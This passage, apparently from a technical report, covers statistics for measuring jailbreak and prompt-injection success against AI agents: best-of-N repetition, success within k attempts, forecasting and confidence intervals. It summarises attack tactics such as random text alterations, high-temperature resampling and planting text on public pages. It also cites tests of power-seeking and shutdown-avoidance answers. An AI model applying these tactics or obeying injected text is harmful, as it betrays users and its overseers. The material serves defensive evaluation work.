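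*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that keeps making random changes to a harmful request, such as altering capitals, until a version works. With 500 altered versions of each request, the attack got harmful answers from GPT-4o to 56% of 159 requests. Sending each request unaltered 500 times got harmful answers to about 2.5% of them. When sent again at temperature 1, the successful versions worked only about 30% of the time.

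Repeating an attack doesn't always produce separate attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that their own jailbreak tests had this problem. One attack used a fixed text, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so a hundred attempts were nearly identical. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran everything. They now check for this problem by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, which should give a figure close to 1. The figure can also be low when a safeguard blocks the attack, because the safeguard may return the same refusal every time.

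### Estimating success within k attempts

A tester who has run a scenario m times and seen c successes could put c/m into the formula in place of p. On average, this gives too low a figure for success within k. A better method is to consider every possible selection of k runs from the m and find the share that includes at least one success:

success within k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The estimator is unbiased if the runs are independent, since each selection is a fair sample of k attempts. The tester calculates the estimate for each scenario and then averages across scenarios. The estimator only works up to k = m, so ten runs can't give an estimate for a hundred attempts.

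Bjarnason and colleagues pair it with the opposite measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed:

all k succeed = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

With six successes in ten runs and k = 3, the first estimator gives 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%, and the second gives 20/120, or 16.7%. Using c/m = 0.6 directly would give 93.6% and 21.6%.

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of coding tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. When scenarios vary in difficulty, the share with at least one success is lower and the share with success every time is higher.

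Success within k is hard to measure when successes are rare. In one test, Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests. The success rate per attempt was 0.22%, and 15 requests had at least one success. When they repeated the test with a new seed and different hardware, the rate per attempt barely changed, at 0.20%, but the number of requests with at least one success fell to 8. With about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, chance strongly affects how many requests have at least one.

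### Who needs which figure

An attacker targeting one company needs to know the chance of success within k attempts against that company's agent. An attacker who plants text on a public page that a thousand agents will each read once needs to know the success rate per attempt. If that rate is 5%, the attacker can expect about 50 hijackings, whether the vulnerability is spread evenly, as with agent A, or concentrated, as with agent B.

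For a defender, success within k attempts in each scenario shows which parts of the product a persistent attacker would break. The probability that all k attempts succeed identifies attacks that work every time, which are the easiest to study and to use for checking a fix. The rate per attempt can mislead a defender choosing between safeguards. Zhang and colleagues compared two on the model Gemma-2-9B: an instruction telling the model to assess each request before answering, and a separate classifier. The instruction stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier 95.6%. But when attackers had 100 attempts per request, they got through on 12 of 100 requests against the instruction and 10 against the classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that a model checking its own input makes a new random decision on every attempt, while a classifier can return the same verdict each time for the same text.

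A buyer who expects occasional, untargeted attacks can estimate how many will succeed by multiplying the success rate per attempt by the number of attacks the agent is likely to read. If a single incident, such as a large payment to a stranger, would be intolerable, the chance of at least one success in k attempts matters more. For utility, the buyer should look at how often all k attempts succeed, since an agent that books the right flight four days out of five still needs somebody to check it every day.

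### One attempt against 392

Confusing these measures can make a method look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established one, both on a Llama 2 model. The new method collected 392 responses to each harmful request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising. The established method got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better. The established method had already produced 500 versions of its attack text, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been fairer to give it 392 attempts using those versions.

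They replicated that study on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting. The success rate for one response stayed near 0.2 at most temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses increased with temperature.

The climb comes from requests that gain a slight chance of success. Suppose that at a low temperature, two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The average success rate is then 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. At a higher temperature, the first two succeed 84% of the time and the other eight 4% of the time. The average for one attempt is still 20%, but the average for 49 attempts rises to 89%, because a request with a 4% chance per attempt has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 49.

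Plain repetition is therefore a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times, at temperature 2 and with no jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap doesn't mean much.

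Chouldechova and colleagues argue that only matching estimands should be compared. For repeated attempts, this means using the same k and the same kind of attempt. Even then, rankings can depend on k. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on GPT-4.1-mini. A trained attack model did better with one attempt, but random changes to the text did better by 15 attempts.

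Success rates measured with different numbers of attempts (k) can still show which model is more vulnerable if the model given fewer attempts has the higher rate. Anthropic notes that one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5 (2.0%). More attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success, so Sol's rate at 15 attempts must also be higher than Opus 5's.

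### Modeling the spread between scenarios

To estimate success beyond the number of runs in a test, a tester needs a model of how p varies between scenarios. The usual choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). If each scenario's p comes from this distribution, the number of successes c in m runs follows the beta-binomial distribution:

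P(c successes in m runs) = C(m, c) × B(c + α, m − c + β) / B(α, β)

B is a standard function called the beta function. A program finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and the model then gives

success within k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

All four of these invented agents have a rate of 5% per attempt.

| How p varies between scenarios | Success within 10 | Success within 100 |
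|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 (agent A) | 40% | 99% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 19 | 34% | 84% |
| Beta, α = 0.05, β = 0.95 | 14% | 23% |
| 0.5 in a tenth of scenarios, otherwise 0 (agent B) | 10% | 10% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives that, for large k, the share of scenarios the attacker has not yet broken shrinks roughly in proportion to k^−α. After many attempts, only scenarios with p close to zero remain, and α determines how many of those there are. If α is 0.4, doubling the number of attempts leaves about 76% of the remaining scenarios unbroken. A smaller α therefore means slower progress for the attacker. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formulas agree with this reading.

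The beta model also implies that every scenario will eventually break, because it gives no scenario a p of exactly zero. That is doubtful for agents. For example, an agent with no tool for sending money will not send any, however many times it is attacked.

### Forecasting from few attempts to many

Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate formed a fairly straight line when plotted against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales. They fitted the line to 1,000 attempts per request and forecast the result at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The forecasts were consistently too low for models where the final success rate was high, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

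Feng and colleagues used the beta-binomial model to forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000. They combined three jailbreak methods, two models and two judges, and used the same 159 harmful requests as Hughes and colleagues. Their best version starts from the success rate measured at m attempts and uses the model only for the growth after that:

success within k ≈ 1 − (1 − success within m) × (m/k)^α

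The average error was 1.66 points. The simple formula, applied to each request's observed rate, had an error of 12.04 points, because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding. With one of the judges, the true figure for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini was 92.6% at 1,000 attempts. The model predicted 89.4%, and the simple formula predicted 77.2%.

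The method can fail badly when the beta distribution has the wrong shape. Zhang and colleagues fitted a version that allowed some requests to have a p of exactly zero. It predicted 55.3% success at 100 attempts, but they had measured 67.0%. They attribute the error to the distribution of p, in which one group of requests succeeded almost every time and a long tail rarely did. They drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. The fitting method also matters. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one earlier method puts too much weight on values near zero even when the true probabilities are spread evenly.

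Biroli disputes that the line is straight. In his model, p is roughly log-normally distributed across requests, with fewer values extremely close to zero than in a beta distribution. The unbroken share therefore falls increasingly fast on the logarithmic plot, which could explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. Biroli fitted his model with up to 100 wordings per request and reports that it extrapolates to 10,000. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model. An outside attacker couldn't do that to a commercial agent, but Biroli found the same overall pattern when he changed characters in the text.

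Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast something different, the most dangerous query in a large set. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's output shows a certain behavior, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large values, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ increases. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to higher scores.

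The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is useful for spotting a coming problem but imprecise, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Over all sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler log-normal method.

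None of these forecasting studies used an agent with tools, and nobody seems to have published a tested forecast for agent hijacking. The closest is a second experiment by Jones and colleagues on "misaligned actions", such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave a model up to 100,000 system prompts, but it only answered multiple-choice questions about what it would do. They acknowledge that these answers may not match its behavior elsewhere. They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts.

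Forecasting is harder for agent tests because each run takes many steps and costs more, and there are often only a few dozen scenarios from which to estimate the spread of p. As a first trial, a researcher could use a test like Anthropic's, with 200 attempts per scenario, fit a model to 20 attempts chosen at random from each scenario, and check its forecast against all 200. Using the first 20 would be riskier, because later attempts would be stronger if the attacker improved during the test.

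### When an attacker can keep trying

CAISI recommends testing with repeated attempts when an attacker can retry at little cost. This applies to an assistant that reads every incoming email, or an agent that reviews every proposed change to a public code project. The price of using the model is rarely an obstacle. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a test with 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o. An attacker can also buy the same product and practice on a private account, so the victim sees only the attack that worked. This practice helps only as much as the victim's configuration resembles the attacker's.

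Anthropic describes its many-attempt tests as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and every further attempt makes detection more likely. Many also get no feedback, because they can't see what the agent did with their text.

A small extension of the formula shows how much detection can help. Suppose each failed attempt alerts the defender with probability d, and the defender then shuts the attacker out. If the attacker otherwise never gives up, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

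p / (p + d − p × d)

With p = 0.02 and no detection, the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and is certain to succeed eventually. If the defender notices 1% of failed attempts, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 67%. It falls to 17% if the defender notices 10% of them, and to 4% if the defender notices 50%, which is twice the chance from a single attempt.

This calculation assumes that the defender can recognize when the next attempt comes from the same attacker. An attacker who writes from a new address each time may avoid being recognized. If the text is on a public page that thousands of agents read once each, no single user sees more than one failed attack, and only a company that monitors many users' agents could notice the pattern.

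## Estimates, margins of error and test size

An attack success rate comes from a limited number of scenarios, wordings and runs, so a second test with different ones would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the test. In a large test, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, and statisticians call this distance the margin of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Many of the papers that do report a margin of error treat every run as independent, which can make the margin several times too small.

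### Scenarios, wordings and runs

With the model version and configuration fixed, let p(s, w) be the probability that a single run of scenario s with wording w succeeds. Averaging over the wordings gives each scenario its own rate, q(s). The uncertainty in the overall mean then depends on three variances:

- S is the variance of q(s) between scenarios.
- W is the variance of p(s, w) between wordings of the same scenario, averaged over the scenarios.
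- R is the chance variation between identical runs, which is p(s, w) × (1 − p(s, w)) averaged over all scenarios and wordings.

For a test with n scenarios, m wordings in each and r runs of each wording, the variance of the mean rate is

Var = S/n + W/(nm) + R/(nmr)

and the standard error is its square root. The formula assumes that the tester draws the scenarios at random from a larger population and draws new wordings for each one. It also assumes that no run affects another and that the judge makes no errors. Real tests rarely meet all of these conditions. If a language model writes the wordings, for example, W describes the wordings that this model tends to produce, which may differ from those of a real attacker.

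Suppose a hypothetical agent has a mean attack success rate of 0.30 per attempt, with S = 0.0625, W = 0.04 and R = 0.1075. Its attack success rate has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across scenarios and, typically, 20 points across wordings within a scenario. The three variances add up to 0.21, which is 0.30 × 0.70, the variance of a single yes-or-no result. A tester with 2,000 runs could divide them in several ways.

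| Scenarios | Wordings per scenario | Runs per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 50 | 5.1 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 points |

In the second row, the variance is 0.0625/40 + 0.04/400 + 0.1075/2,000 = 0.0017, and more than 90% of it comes from the scenarios. With only 40 scenarios, the standard error could not fall below 4.0 points, even with unlimited runs.

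A tester who treats all 2,000 runs as independent gets a standard error of √(0.21/2,000), or 1.0 points, for every row, which is correct only for the last row. For the second row, the tester would report a rate of 30% with an interval of 28% to 32%, when the correct interval is 22% to 38%.

The best design also depends on costs, because a new scenario takes more work than another run. If every run uses a new wording and wordings cost nothing, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is

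√[(W + R)/S × (cost of a scenario / cost of a run)]

For this agent, that is about 5 runs if a scenario costs ten times as much as a run, and about 15 if it costs a hundred times as much. To estimate W and R separately, a tester has to repeat at least some of the wordings.

Setting the temperature to 0 is not a good way to reduce R, because it can increase S. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and doing this triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

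### Wordings shared by all scenarios

Many test designers write a few attack templates and insert each attacker's goal into them, so every scenario uses the same wordings. An unusually strong template may then succeed more often in every scenario. If W comes entirely from the templates, so that a good template is equally good in every scenario, its term in the formula is W/m instead of W/(nm). With 40 scenarios, 10 shared templates and 5 runs, the standard error rises from 4.1 to 7.5 points. Using 200 scenarios would lower it only to 6.6 points, because the test would still have ten templates.

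With a single template, the standard error of the estimated average over all wordings would be about 20 points, however many scenarios the test had. Someone who only wants the rate for that template can drop the wording term, but should then present the result as the rate for one template.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) lists wording as one of three sources of variance in an attack success rate. It tests ten types of injection that try to make an agent leak data, with 20 trials of each. Against GPT-4o-mini, one type succeeded in all 20 trials and the other nine never did. The pooled success rate is 20 in 200, or 10%, and a standard interval that treats the trials as independent runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. As evidence about other types of attack, however, these results are closer to one success in ten trials, for which the same method gives an interval from 2% to 40%.

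Scenarios can also overlap by sharing a user task or an attacker goal. AgentDojo's original 629 scenarios combine 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals. At an attack success rate of 30%, 629 independent scenarios would give a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If success rates varied between attacker goals with a variance of 0.04, that variation alone would contribute at least 3.8 points to the standard error.

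### When to drop the scenario term

The term S/n reflects the chance that another set of scenarios would have given a different result. If the tested scenarios are the only ones of interest, the tester should leave the term out. This applies to a company that has tested all 40 of the fixed workflows its agent performs, and to anyone who only wants to know how a model does on a particular benchmark. In the invented example, with ten separate wordings per scenario and five runs of each, leaving out S/n lowers the standard error from 4.1 to 1.2 points. If the wordings are also the only ones of interest, only the R term remains and the standard error is 0.7 points.

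*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of questions similar to the benchmark's. The paper's analysis of 22 language models found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Security testers usually want the generalized figure, since attackers aren't limited to the scenarios in a test.

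When a tester covers most but not all of a population, the scenario term shrinks by the share already tested, to (1 − n/N) × S/n, where N is the population size. In the example, testing 40 of 50 workflows gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's default attack succeeded against Gemini-2.5-Flash in 23.6% of 949 scenarios, with a 95% interval from 21.0% to 26.4%. This interval is wider than necessary for estimating the success rate on those 949 scenarios, because its formula includes variation between scenarios. It is too narrow to apply to agents' tasks in general, because the scenarios share user tasks and goals and all use one attack.

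### Clustered standard errors

A tester can get a valid standard error without estimating S, W and R. If each scenario has its own wordings, the tester can average all the runs in each scenario, take the standard deviation of the n averages, and divide by √n. The spread of the averages includes all three sources of variance.

The clustered standard error does almost the same thing and also works when scenarios have different numbers of runs. Miller recommends it for questions that come in related groups. If y_i is the result of run i, ȳ is the overall mean and N is the total number of runs, the clustered variance is

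(1/N²) × Σ over scenarios of [Σ over runs in the scenario of (y_i − ȳ)]²

When the runs in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from the mean add up before the sum is squared, which makes the variance larger. When the runs are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary variance.

Miller calculated clustered standard errors for results from Anthropic's models. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times the ordinary one on a test with 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, which is the closest parallel to rewording an attack.

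Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a fair number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 mathematics problems, either from 100 different question templates or as ten variants of each of ten templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates (the cluster bootstrap) raised this to 85%. In a test with 40 coding tasks from two software projects, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because there was no other project to resample.

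Qiu's remedy is to estimate from earlier results how similar the outcomes within a cluster are. If ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster and V is the number of outcomes per cluster, the ordinary margin of error needs multiplying by

√[1 + (V − 1) × ρ]

For the mathematics problems, ρ was 0.74 and the factor was 2.8 for ten variants per template. The wider intervals contained the true score at least 93% of the time. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from a pilot with at least 15 sources, or from the published results of earlier systems on the same benchmark. However, ρ can differ between models. The correction also failed when the score was success within 16 attempts. With ten templates, the wider intervals for that score contained the true value only 76% of the time.

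In security tests, the choice of cluster matters as much as the formula. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a study of customer-service agents, resamples each combination of a scenario and an injected message as one unit. This accounts for several models and judges responding to the same message, but it treats different messages in the same scenario as independent.

### Intervals for small samples

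The margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The method fails most clearly when a test has no successes. The estimated rate is then 0, so the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/n) = 0 and the interval has no width.

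In simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also performed badly. Arawjo also warns about bootstrap intervals for small tests, based on simulations.

One alternative is the Wilson interval. If p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of independent cases and z = 1.96, its limits are

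[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Another method is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. It contains every rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one and a result at least as low would each have at least a 2.5% chance of occurring. The table applies these methods to three results from earlier sections: no successes with ten paraphrases in GitInject, one breached scenario out of 14 in the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, and 5 successes in 20 for Rashidi's plain instruction.

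| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% |
| 1 of 14 | −6.3% to 20.6% | 1.3% to 31.5% | 0.2% to 33.9% |
| 5 of 20 | 6.0% to 44.0% | 11.2% to 46.9% | 8.7% to 49.1% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. But it is usually wider than it needs to be, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. For a safety claim, the extra width is only a minor drawback. In recent work on agent security, *The Framing Gap* and *Learning to Inject* report Wilson intervals, while *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, gives exact intervals for its agent tests.

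Both methods assume independent cases. If a test runs each of 40 scenarios 50 times, neither formula should use n = 2,000, because runs of the same scenario are not independent. A tester can instead count each scenario once, for example as breached or not breached within a fixed number of attempts.

Intervals of this type don't account for the judge's errors. Arawjo warns that close agreement between a language-model judge and people doesn't make it safe to run statistical tests on the judge's raw verdicts. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" would have led to a highly significant but false finding. An interval that accounts for the judge's errors has to use the rate corrected for them and include the uncertainty of that correction.

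### What zero successes can rule out

If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, this limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is slightly lower than the top of the exact interval in the table because that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

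| Result | Upper limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45% | Repeating one wording in one scenario, as in GitInject's main tests |
| 0 of 10 | 26% | New paraphrases from the same source, as in GitInject's paraphrase test |
| 0 of 129 | 2.3% | Similar web environments, each attacked ten times, as in Anthropic's July test of Claude Opus 5 with auto mode |

The browser test included 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 environments. The safer sample size is 129, because repeated attempts in one environment are not independent evidence about other environments. Using 1,290 would lower the limit to 0.23%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent cases without a successful attack.

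The limit applies only to attacks and scenarios like those in the test. A different type of attack may succeed every time, and so may a wording that an attacker finds by searching. For example, a larger sample of Gray Swan's earlier coding attacks on Opus 5 would have narrowed the interval without making it more informative about the company's stronger attacker.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

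A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. In the simplest version, every rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible. After c successes in n independent cases, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c. A tester can use it to calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds a chosen threshold. After no successes in 129 cases, the probability that the true rate is above 1% is 0.99^130, or 27%.

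Hierarchical models extend this to scenarios and wordings. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, apply them to AI evaluations in general. For an attack test, such a model could be

log-odds of success = overall level + scenario effect + wording effect

where the scenario effects come from one normal distribution and the wording effects from another. The program estimates the spread of both distributions along with the effects themselves.

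The main advantage of these models is partial pooling, in which each scenario's estimate draws on the results of the others. Suppose each run in the invented example uses a new wording and the scenarios' rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0625. A scenario with no successes in five runs gets an estimated rate of about 10%, and one with five successes gets 78%. For a scenario with no successes in 50 runs, the estimate is 1.4%, because its own results outweigh the average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend these models for tests with fewer than 20 data points.

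Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian model with clusters was the only method they tried that gave accurate intervals for small clustered tests. Even clustered standard errors produced intervals that were too narrow. But their main simulations favored the Bayesian method because they generated the data from the same distributions that the method used as priors. When they changed those distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

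*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning depended about a quarter as much on the amount of data as the bootstrap's did. This is useful when agent tests are expensive, but the stable estimates may still be inaccurate. Pooling pulls estimates toward the average, which makes them more stable even when an unusual scenario is far from that average.

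The closest application to security is Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. Their model uses numerical representations of the texts to group similar prompts automatically, then allows for the dependence within each group. On benchmarks of resistance to attack, it reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. This could help when a set of attacks contains many near-copies that nobody has labeled.

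These models take more skill to use than standard errors. The tester has to choose priors and check that the fitting program has converged, and a poor model can produce precise but wrong estimates. With hundreds of scenarios and one question to answer, clustered standard errors are usually good enough.

### Many wordings at low cost

A mean over wordings can hide a dangerous minority, but running every wording in every scenario is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present a method called PromptEval that runs only a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. It gives each prompt template i a strength θ_i and each test question j a difficulty β_j, and estimates

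P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

The method balances its sampling so that each template and each question gets roughly the same number of runs. It then combines the observed results with the predictions to estimate each template's score and the distribution of scores.

On a large set of exam questions, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates with only as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. In most cases, 200 runs were enough for an accurate median. The extremes needed more runs, which is a drawback for security testers, who care most about the strongest wordings.

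For attacks, θ_i would be the strength of a wording and β_j the resistance of a scenario. The basic model assumes that a wording that is stronger in one scenario is stronger in all of them. It would fail if one wording worked only in the first scenario and another only in the second, because it would give both the same moderate strength. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on ordinary benchmarks, not attacks, so a tester should first run every combination in a small subset and check the predictions against the results.

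### Comparing two systems

When two systems face the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario is more precise than comparing their averages. Some scenarios are harder to attack than others on both systems, and this shared variation cancels out in the differences. The variance of the difference between the two mean rates is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)] / n

where the variances and the covariance refer to the scenarios' results on systems A and B. When the two systems' results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, as in an example from Miller, pairing halves the variance compared with separate sets of questions. Miller's paper puts the reduction at a third, but that is an arithmetic slip.

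Suppose a tester runs one attack in each of 200 scenarios on both systems.

| | B hijacked | B not hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked | 10 | 20 |
| A not hijacked | 8 | 162 |

The attack success rates are 15% for A and 9% for B. An ordinary comparison of these rates gives a p-value of about 0.06. McNemar's test uses only the 28 scenarios where the attack succeeded against one system but not the other. It succeeded against only A in 20 of them and only B in 8. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each of these scenarios would be as likely to be a success against A as against B, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.036.

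*Learning to Inject* used McNemar's test to compare its automated attack with the best template, and found p = 0.031 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exact test gives the same p-value when the two attacks have different outcomes on only six scenarios and all six favor the same attack. With fewer than six such differences, the p-value cannot fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, however many scenarios the test has.

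With several wordings or runs per scenario, the tester should first average each system's results within the scenario, then subtract one system's average from the other's and calculate the standard error from the n differences. If all the scenarios share a few templates, the calculation must also include the effect of wording. Arawjo points out that two systems can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is not a substitute for this calculation.

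### When there are many comparisons

A significance threshold of 0.05 allows a false positive in 5% of comparisons between equally vulnerable systems. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models, which form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally vulnerable, comparing every pair would still produce about four significant differences on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, here 0.05, by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but limits the chance of any false positive to the same level. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For three defenses with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.017 for each. All three are significant under Holm's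 method, because the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, uses Holm's method and a Wilson-based interval for differences. Arawjo notes that Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary, especially when all the comparisons use the same scenarios, because their results are strongly correlated. His software, evalstats, widens the intervals jointly instead. Another package, *evalci* (2026), also offers clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests.

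Luettgau and colleagues consider a correction unnecessary in a hierarchical model, because the model estimates all the systems together and pulls extreme results toward the average. This is reasonable if the model describes the systems well. However, the model doesn't correct for a tester trying many judges, subsets or definitions of success and publishing only the most striking result.

### How large a test has to be

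The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For two systems with rates p₁ and p₂, each tested on its own independent cases, a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80% require about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases per system. Distinguishing 20% from 10% takes about 200 cases, while distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. The second comparison also involves a halving of the rate, but successes are so rare that a much larger test is needed to count enough of them.

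Few agent tests have 2,300 scenarios, let alone independent ones. Anthropic's browser test had 129 environments in July and 110 in September. Pairing, or testing both systems on the same scenarios, helps most if the better system is hijacked only in scenarios where the other one is hijacked too. Then about 800 scenarios are enough to distinguish a 2% hijacking rate from a 1% rate. Without that overlap, pairing barely reduces the number of scenarios needed.

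Running each scenario more times can help detect smaller differences when results vary a lot between runs. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Even unlimited answers per question would not remove the variation between questions.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times to run their benchmark of 500 coding tasks. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between complete runs, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures include only R, because the tasks stay the same. They apply to comparing agents on those 500 tasks, and a tester who wants to generalize to other tasks also needs more tasks.

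Before choosing a test size, a tester can estimate the variances from a pilot or an earlier version of the test. If the largest feasible test is too small to detect a difference that matters, a finding of "no significant difference" would be close to meaningless. The tester would do better to report the interval for the difference, which shows how large a difference is still consistent with the data.

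### What a report has to state

Consistent practices for reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only if the tester defines what counts as success, which population of attack goals the test represents, and what the attacker knows and can do. The table below lists the other details a reader needs to repeat the test and check its margin of error, with an invented test as an example in the right-hand column.

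| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Mean success rate per attempt, over office tasks similar to those tested |
| Scenarios | 200, drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, with a different user task and attacker goal in each |
| Wordings | 10 per scenario, written separately for each one and fixed before the first run |
| Runs | One per wording, 2,000 in total; 14 crashed and were repeated |
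| Attacker | No access to the agent's replies and no revision of attacks |
| Model | Dated version, with a log of which model answered each request |
| Configuration | Full system prompt, tools, reasoning mode, temperature and safeguards |
| Judge | A program that checks the final state, plus a human review of 100 runs |
| Result | 30%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 34%, clustered by scenario |
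| Comparisons | Three planned, paired by scenario, with Holm's correction |
| Utility | Share of user tasks completed, with and without attacks |

If a language model acts as the judge, the report should also give the judge's version, temperature and full prompt. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 versions of its instructions, 36% of the versions changed the ranking of four models.

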